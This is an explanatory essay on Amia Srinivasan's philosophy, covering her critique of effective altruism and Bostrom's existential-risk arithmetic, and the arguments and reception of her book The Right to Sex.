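Srinivasan thinks MacAskill's cheerful tone hides a much more demanding philosophy. In 1972 Peter Singer compared buying luxuries instead of giving to the poor with letting a child drown to keep one's clothes clean. If distance makes no moral difference, even buying a second pair of shoes may be wrong. Yet MacAskill suggests that readers start by giving 10 per cent of their income, and tells them that a "cushy lifestyle" is fine as long as they give a lot. To Srinivasan, this leaves unclear whether people must do the most good they can, which would require them to overhaul their lives, or need only try to make things better, which every decent person already accepts.

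In *A philosophical introduction to effective altruism*, a post about a piece he wrote for *The Norton Introduction to Ethics*, MacAskill takes a position in between. He argues that most middle-class or wealthier people in rich countries are obliged to devote a good part of their lives to helping others. He says they must be effective altruists with the resources they owe to that duty, which means trying to do the most good they can without violating anyone's rights.

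This removes the inconsistency and isn't a platitude, since many donors choose a charity because it is close to their hearts. But it doesn't explain the size of the share. One reader of the post asked why the duty should fall only on the better-off in rich countries, and whether a rich person could escape it by moving to a poor one. Singer's argument doesn't naturally lead to a limit of a tenth. A utilitarian might defend that figure as the one that persuades the most people to give, but then it is a tactic and the real duty is larger, roughly as Srinivasan suspected.

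### The bereaved friend

Suppose a friend is bereaved, and you can either spend a few hours consoling her or earn some money for an effective charity. According to Srinivasan, a strict utilitarian must tell you to earn the money, while a more moderate one will let you stay if you have done enough good elsewhere. She thinks even the moderate view misunderstands the situation, and that you should stay "because it's your friend that is in distress", however much good you have done elsewhere.

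Srinivasan makes a similar point about work. MacAskill once argued that the harm a banker does is morally irrelevant if another banker would have done it anyway. He compared the philanthropic banker to Oskar Schindler, who provided the Nazis with munitions to save 1,200 Jews. By 2015 he had retreated from this view, partly because there is good economic reason to think that going into banking increases the total number of bankers. Srinivasan's objection doesn't depend on the number of bankers. She says that it's your life, and that what you do with it matters morally, as well as what happens because of it.

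Srinivasan's hardest case for MacAskill comes from his own book. He visited a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistulas, an injury usually caused by childbirth, and hugged some of the patients. He later decided not to give to the hospital's main charitable backer because he could help more people elsewhere. He wrote that it was "arbitrary" that he had seen this problem up close. Srinivasan agrees, and adds that it is just as arbitrary which friends and family we have. She thinks such accidents take on a different meaning once people have built their lives around them, and that even a brief hug or word of thanks might change what we owe.

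McMahan recognises this as Bernard Williams's objection to utilitarianism. He replies that if having a life of my own can excuse me from saving a stranger, it should also excuse me from the duty not to kill one, provided the killing matters as much to my projects. Many people would answer that the duty not to kill is stricter. The reply also misses Srinivasan's point about the friend. She thinks utilitarians give the wrong reason for staying even when they let you stay, which is a different complaint from wanting to be excused from a duty.

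McMahan does better when he points out that effective altruism doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Singer's early argument, like Peter Unger's later one, started from an intuition that most people share. An effective altruist can therefore say that a friend's grief gives you a distinct kind of reason, and use the calculations only for the money you set aside for strangers. This reply doesn't address the hospital case, though, because MacAskill was choosing among strangers there, some of whom he had met.

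In his Norton piece he argues that personal attachment doesn't justify favouring a cause, giving the example of a doctor who must save two people rather than one. The reader who had questioned the limit to rich countries also objected that doctors have special duties at work, and that the same doctor, running a charity marathon, could surely raise money for any cause she liked. Srinivasan had made a related complaint in 2015, that MacAskill sees us all as emergency doctors forced into triage.

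### The passage on AI

The essay's title comes from two paragraphs about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the summer of 2015, effective altruists held a conference at Google's headquarters in California. Srinivasan relies on a report by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended and found that talk of such risks, especially from AI, dominated much of the conference. She traces this interest to a calculation by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

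Bostrom estimates that 10⁵² people could live in the future if humanity masters interstellar travel and learns to upload minds to computers. Allow only a 1 per cent chance that this is right. Then suppose that someone can reduce the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰.

Srinivasan writes that this is worth "a hundred billion times" as much as saving a billion people. That multiple, 10¹¹, is ten billion times too small; the correct one is 10²¹. She repeats the error from Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. A reader worked through the calculation in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, an online discussion among effective altruists, and another confirmed that Bostrom's answer was wrong.

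Bostrom calculates a more cautious version of the estimate correctly. It ignores space travel and software minds and assumes 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves 10⁸ lives in expectation, which is a hundred times a million, as Bostrom says. David Thorstad quotes this version in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, at the start of a series on how people have inflated such estimates.

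The mistake doesn't weaken Srinivasan's argument. She wants readers to balk at a method that ranks a minute chance of preventing extinction above helping people alive now, and the correct figure makes the ranking more extreme. But she doesn't say which step of the method is wrong. Perhaps people who may never exist matter less than people who do. Perhaps nobody can know that a project reduces a risk by 10⁻²⁰ rather than raising it by as much. Or perhaps expected value is a bad guide when the probabilities are this small. A defender of Bostrom would answer each of these objections differently.

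She spends more effort on why the conclusion appeals to people in technology. Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk had all funded research on existential risk, and she asks: "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" It's fair to suspect a method whose figures are loose enough to produce the answer its users would like. But this argument challenges a belief by explaining its origin, and in her later work on genealogy she doubts that a belief's origin is enough to discredit it. Effective altruists also replied that many of them had started with global poverty, had no background in computing, and had been persuaded to focus on AI only after years of argument.

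Srinivasan also says that their favoured solution is to put more money into AI research, or "computers". This blurs the difference between research on making AI safe, which the people she has in mind wanted, and research that speeds up AI progress, which many of them were wary of funding. She doesn't discuss whether AI could become dangerous, so her passage isn't evidence either way.

Her objection to tiny probabilities also does not apply to people who think the danger from AI is serious and near, as some AI researchers now do. They have reason to worry for the people alive today, without relying on Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² possible future lives.

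Berkey finds a tension between this complaint and the political one. Effective altruists who work on existential risk choose a small chance of an enormous benefit over a near-certain modest one, as revolutionaries do. He suspects that many critics think this work misguided, and he can't see what principle would rank their own long shots above both existential risk work and malaria nets. Srinivasan could reply that she has better reasons to believe in political change than anyone has to believe in Bostrom's figures, but she would then be comparing probabilities.

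### What she has written since

*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (Adams, Crary and Gruen, 2023) collects essays by critics of effective altruism, many of them involved in animal advocacy. Srinivasan's foreword is harsher than her 2015 review, which called the movement conservative and said that this probably comforted people who liked things as they were. In the foreword, she asks whether the movement harms those it promised to help, by eroding democratic decisions and reinforcing the structures that make them suffer. She also applies the idea of ideology from her academic papers to this movement of philosophers, asking whether it has "the ideological function of buttressing systems of oppression" while it reassures its members that they have done nothing wrong.

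She puts these charges as questions and leaves the contributors to answer them. Some are activists who say that effective altruists have made their own work harder to fund. In *The Poverty of Effective Altruism*, published by Oxford Public Philosophy, Dan Boscov-Ellen finds their accounts devastating. The accounts describe real harm, but to show that the movement does harm overall, someone would have to compare that harm with what the money achieved elsewhere, a kind of comparison that several contributors distrust.

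In the foreword, Srinivasan also answers the defence that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from backing radical change. She wants to judge the movement as it exists, by whom it empowers and whom it silences. She complains that its members treat the struggles of workers, women, colonised peoples and others as "negative examples" when they could learn from them. She still accepts that many effective altruists really want to make the world better.

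She adds that some critics have found fault with the principles too. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary, one of the book's editors, attacks the view that protecting humanity's distant future should be a moral priority. Crary argues that nobody can recognise systematic injustice from an impartial "point of view of the universe", because recognising it requires knowledge of history and of how institutions work. She also asks why Ord and MacAskill rank AI above environmental collapse, which is already killing people and could cause the political instability that makes other disasters more likely. She guesses that AI looks to them like a problem they can tackle with the tools they already have.

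In a CV from about 2023 or 2024, Srinivasan lists a chapter called "Effective Altruism and its Limits" as forthcoming in *The Norton Introduction to Ethics*, the textbook for which MacAskill wrote his introduction. None of the papers, essays and talks on the CV has AI in its title.

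## The Right to Sex and the politics of desire

On 22 March 2018, a few months after #MeToo began, the London Review of Books published the essay that made Srinivasan widely known. *Does anyone have the right to sex?* (Srinivasan, 2018) opens with Elliot Rodger, a 22-year-old college dropout. In May 2014 Rodger killed six people in Isla Vista, California, wounded fourteen others and then shot himself. He left a 107,000-word manifesto blaming women for refusing him sex and promising to punish them. Online, "incels" (involuntary celibates), men who think women owe them sex, came to regard him as a martyr.

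### Desire and consent

Feminist commentators answered that no woman had any obligation to sleep with Rodger. Srinivasan agrees, and treats it as an axiom that nobody owes anybody sex. But she thinks the commentators said too little about desire. Rodger wanted blonde sorority women, and he felt inadequate as a short, clumsy, mixed-race boy. Both feelings came from a ranking of bodies that he didn't invent. She doesn't excuse him. Boys had bullied him, but he blamed girls, and she thinks women avoided him at least partly because he was a creep. She told an interviewer in The Nation's *Desire in Our Times* that incels "just want to be on top of the hierarchies".

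Some of her evidence for the ranking comes from dating apps. In a web series from Grindr, an app for gay men, an East Asian man and a white man swapped profiles. Hardly anyone approached the white man while he used the Asian man's profile, and those who did preferred Asian men. The Asian man, using the white man's profile, received many messages from interested men. One episode of a web series is weak evidence, but some users also write "no blacks" or "no fats" on their profiles, which is more direct evidence.

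A man who writes this violates nobody's consent, so feminists who judge sex only by consent have no grounds to criticise him. Srinivasan traces this focus on consent to a debate among feminists. From the late 1970s the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that male domination shapes what people find arousing, women included. Ellen Willis and other "pro-sex" feminists replied that this denied women pleasure and offered them a false moral superiority in exchange. Willis's side mostly won, and feminists came to treat sex as "merely wanted or unwanted". Srinivasan compares this to judging a labour market only by whether buyer and seller agreed, without asking why one of them has to sell. She understands why feminists are wary of questioning women's desires, since people who tell women what they really want may end up dominating them. But Willis also asked what women would choose if they had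 a real choice, and Srinivasan thinks feminists are in danger of forgetting that question.

Incels believe that others owe them sex, and the idea that prejudice makes some people undesirable may seem to support them. The writer Rebecca Solnit argued against such entitlement by saying that you don't get to share someone's sandwich unless they want to share it. Srinivasan imagines a girl whose classmates share their sandwiches with each other but not with her, because she is brown, fat or disabled. No child has to share with her, but saying so is hardly an adequate response. A teacher could reasonably introduce a rule of equal sharing, whereas a state that did the same for sex would be grossly authoritarian. Srinivasan concludes that "sex is not a sandwich", a sentence The Paris Review (2021) credits to her. Solnit wrote to the magazine that she had made the narrower point that when you are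 the sandwich, you decide who gets a bite, and Srinivasan entirely agreed.

Srinivasan's proposal is modest. Preferences change, sometimes because people try to change them. The writer Lindy West, for example, studied photographs of fat women and asked herself what it would be like to see them as beautiful. Srinivasan asks whether we all have "a duty to transfigure, as best we can, our desires", though she never quite says yes. She rejects any scheme for sharing out sex, and she doesn't want feminists to shame people or tell women they can't enjoy what they enjoy. More inclusive sex education and more diverse advertising might help, but she thinks it naive to expect them to free desire from discrimination.

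The position is consistent. Nobody has a right to another person's friendship either, but someone who lives in a racially mixed city and has only white friends might ask himself why. He could try to change without owing any particular person his friendship. The American Conservative's *Making Love Like An Intellectual* called Srinivasan's piece "utter insanity" and an example of how "the contemporary totalitarian mind thinks", although she warns against authoritarianism several times in the essay.

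### Andrea Long Chu's objection

In "On Liking Women", which Srinivasan discusses in the 2018 essay, the critic Andrea Long Chu described her gender transition as a matter of desire. She wanted to wear lipstick and bikini tops and to be someone's girlfriend, and knew that many feminists would disapprove. She concluded that "nothing good comes of forcing desire to conform to political principle". Srinivasan replied that if all desires are beyond criticism, so are those that exclude trans women, including the desire not to share womanhood with them.

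Chu responded that April, when Anastasia Berg asked her in *Wanting Bad Things* whether people should change their desires if they could. Chu described a woman who dislikes her body when she looks in the mirror. She said the woman could correctly blame patriarchy and the cosmetics industry, but would not feel better, and might feel worse because she would now think she was stupid as well as ugly.

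Chu's other example concerns feminine non-binary people who have trouble finding dates on Tinder. A journalist had suggested that gay men should become more open to them. Chu suspects that both groups want the same thing, a partner masculine enough to pass as straight, so if that desire is suspect, it is suspect in both groups. She fears that moralism about the desires of oppressors can become "a shell corporation for moralism about the desires of the oppressed". She thinks the oppressed should be free to want things that are bad for them.

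Srinivasan answers in "The Politics of Desire", a coda she added to the essay for her 2021 book. She says she wants to free desire from the injustice that already constrains it, and isn't asking people to make their desires obey justice. She discusses a letter from a gay man who, as The Nation's *The Contours of Desire* recounts, "deliberately and consciously" worked to see his fat partner as sexy, and asks whether that was an act of discipline or love. In an interview with The Philosopher, she distinguished desires that people aren't supposed to have from desires that express and promote domination; a man who refuses to sleep with people of colour may even be anxious to avoid transgression.

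This distinction works well for the racist profile but less well for Chu's Tinder example. In the same interview, Srinivasan questions the gay man who wants only straight-acting partners. Other gay men may reject him as too feminine, so she seems willing to question the desires of the oppressed, as Chu feared. The letter is also weaker support than it looks, because its writer was learning to desire someone he was already with, which is probably easier than learning to desire strangers.

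### False accusation and pornography

Bloomsbury published *The Right to Sex* in Britain in August 2021, and Farrar, Straus and Giroux published it in the United States on 21 September. It contains the 2018 essay, the coda and four other essays.

"The Conspiracy against Men" is about the fear that #MeToo has put every man at risk of false accusation. Srinivasan thinks powerful men have little to fear. Many of those whom women have exposed are "disgraced but loved, ruined but rich", a phrase quoted in Solidarity's *Challenging the Comfortable*. In the United States, false accusations of rape have endangered black men above all, so Srinivasan is wary of a rule that everyone should always believe women. As Caitlín Doherty puts it in New Left Review's *Quad of Mirrors*, following such a rule can mean overlooking and compounding other injustices.

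In "Talking to My Students about Porn", Srinivasan argues that pornography now serves as sex education for many young people. She had expected her Oxford students to find the anti-pornography feminism of MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin out of date. Instead they told her that pornography had given them a script for sex before they had any experience of it, including what to want and who should be in charge. "Sex for my students is what porn says it is," she writes. She doesn't want a ban, partly because the state can't control the internet and partly because the law would punish women who make a living from pornography. She also doesn't trust schools to fix the problem, since many teachers watch pornography too. She recommends a "negative education", which would remind young people that they have the authority to decide what sex is.

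The New Left Review critic calls this conclusion an evasion. Srinivasan says that pornography isn't pedagogy but often functions as if it were, and the critic replies that either it educates or it doesn't. That reply seems too quick, because people can learn a lot from a source that shouldn't be teaching them. The critic's other objections are stronger. Students who choose a course on feminism at Oxford are a poor sample of young adults, and it's impossible to tell from their testimony which effects came from pornography and which from everything else they grew up with. The critic also remarks that Srinivasan, after writing so much about social power, ends by asking individuals to escape it through imagination.

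Jeffrey Frank, who writes on the philosophy of education, reviewed the book in 2023 for the journal *Studies in Philosophy and Education*. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists the review as *Negative Education and the Transfiguration of Desire*, a title that refers to both Srinivasan's proposal for young people and the duty she had raised in 2018. She replied in the same issue with *Ambivalent Education*. Ambivalence had also been her theme in 2018, when she asked how feminists could maintain that nobody has a right to be desired and still treat desire as political.

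### Teachers and students

"On Not Sleeping with Your Students" draws heavily on "Sex as a Pedagogical Failure", an article that the *Yale Law Journal* published in February 2020. The article begins with Yale's decision in 2010 to forbid academics from having sex with any undergraduate. Before that, the rule had covered only students they supervised or were likely to supervise. The usual justification for such rules is that a professor has so much power over a student that she can't genuinely consent. Srinivasan thinks this treats women like children and takes their yes to mean no, much as a rapist takes their no to mean yes.

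Srinivasan argues that a professor who has sex with a student does wrong even if the student consents and is in love. In her view, the point of the relationship is to reduce the difference in knowledge between teacher and student. The student may find that difference exciting and long to have what the teacher has. A professor who uses that longing for his own gratification has failed at teaching.

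She supports this with Freud's account of transference, in which patients direct feelings from childhood at their analyst. Jane Gallop, a literature professor whose university found that she had broken its rule on "consensual amorous relations", had used the same idea to defend erotic teaching. Gallop argued that if students fall in love with good teachers, a ban on such relations might ban teaching itself. Srinivasan points out that Freud absolutely forbade analysts to sleep with their patients. His reason was that sex would wreck the purpose of analysis, and he needed no general principle about consent or power. She thinks teachers can reason similarly from the purpose of education.

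Srinivasan's main example is a student's letter to James Kincaid, an English professor. The student wrote that poems "don't mean a thing to me until you start talking", and hoped he would keep it up. Kincaid published the letter and read it as flirtation. Srinivasan considers several other readings. The student may want to be like him, may not know whether she wants to be like him or to have him, or may think that sleeping with him is a way of becoming like him. She may also have decided that she can never be like him and that he is the next best thing. Srinivasan thinks that in every case Kincaid's job is to direct the student's desire towards poetry.

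Srinivasan argues that gender makes the failure worse, because women learn to interpret admiration for a man as desire for him, while men who admire a male professor learn to want to be him. Professors who sleep with women students, she argues, exploit and reinforce this training. She quotes a former student who ran errands for her professor-boyfriend and felt humiliated in front of his colleagues, who were also her teachers. In a 1986 survey of 464 women psychologists, 17 per cent said they had had sex with their professors during graduate school, and those women judged the relationships more harshly in retrospect. The survey covered only one profession, and because it missed women who had left the field, it may understate the harm.

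On this basis she argues that such relationships can be sex discrimination under Title IX, the American law on equal access to education, even when they aren't harassment. But she doubts that universities should enforce this idea. At Colgate University in 2013–14, 4.2 per cent of students were black, yet black men faced half the accusations of sexual violence. In the 1980s Louisiana State University punished a lesbian graduate student for a relationship with a first-year she didn't teach, but did nothing about a male professor who was sleeping with a student he graded. Srinivasan would rather have academics work out their own professional ethics, as therapists did.

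The New Left Review critic says that Srinivasan dismisses women's desire as false consciousness, because she calls it "wildly implausible" that the student merely wants sex. But that remark is about one letter, and the article accepts that students can feel real desire and love. Still, a teacher deciding what a student's longing is really for is uncomfortable. Srinivasan partly admits this, and advises teachers not to tell students that they aren't in love, but to treat them as if their energy were already going into learning.

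Her argument also doesn't clearly support the blanket ban that Yale adopted. A physicist who dates a history undergraduate he will never teach may be acting badly, but it is hard to say that he has failed her as a teacher. Srinivasan admits that her picture of teaching assumes small classes and students with time to think. The political theorist Corey Robin had criticised such pictures as elitist in an essay that put her off writing the article for a while.

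### Prisons

In the last essay, "Sex, Carceralism, and Capitalism", Srinivasan opposes feminists who rely on police and prisons to protect women. She thinks the state will use them mainly against poor people, sex workers and people of colour. Once the carceral machine is running, she warns, "you cannot pick and choose whom it will mow down". She disagrees with MacKinnon, who wants to prohibit the sex trade and says that decriminalisation legitimises "sexual abuse as a job". Srinivasan would give women housing, childcare, decent work and a basic income, so that they can afford to leave violent men or refuse work they don't want.

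The philosopher Lori Watson agrees that nobody has a right to sex, but her *Critical reflections on The Right to Sex* (2022) raises concerns about the argument for abolishing prisons. An obvious difficulty is that a basic income might reduce violence over a generation, but a woman whose husband is beating her needs someone to stop him immediately. The Nation's reviewer, who admires the book, notes that Srinivasan calls punishment inadequate but gives no firm answer on how to prevent violence against women.

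### Reception

The book became a bestseller, was shortlisted for two prizes and won an award from Blackwell's, the Oxford bookseller. It has been translated into languages including French, German and Spanish.

Reviewers disagreed about how new the book was. The Los Angeles Times' *Is a new book feminism's next new wave or yesterday's backlash?* (2021) found it "a bit like old news", while The Nation praised its recovery of older feminists as new thinking. Joanna Williams wrote in *The end of sex* (2021), for the online magazine *Spiked*, that sex scares feminists who came of age with #MeToo. That is an odd charge against Srinivasan, whose title essay ends with the hope that desire will take people by surprise. The columnist Katha Pollitt thought the book's concerns particularly interested the young. In *What should feminist theory be?*, Srinivasan asked why anyone would think that of sexual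 violence, the state or the family.

Several critics felt the book stays too close to the university. The reviewer in The Nation observes that Srinivasan's classroom is the only place in the book where people change their minds together, and asks whether liberation is "to be found only at Oxford". The reviewer wanted more on how earlier feminists made such places for themselves. In 1969, for example, the New York group Redstockings disrupted a hearing on abortion law where the speakers were twelve men and a nun. A month later the group held a public meeting where women described their experiences of sex, pregnancy and doctors.
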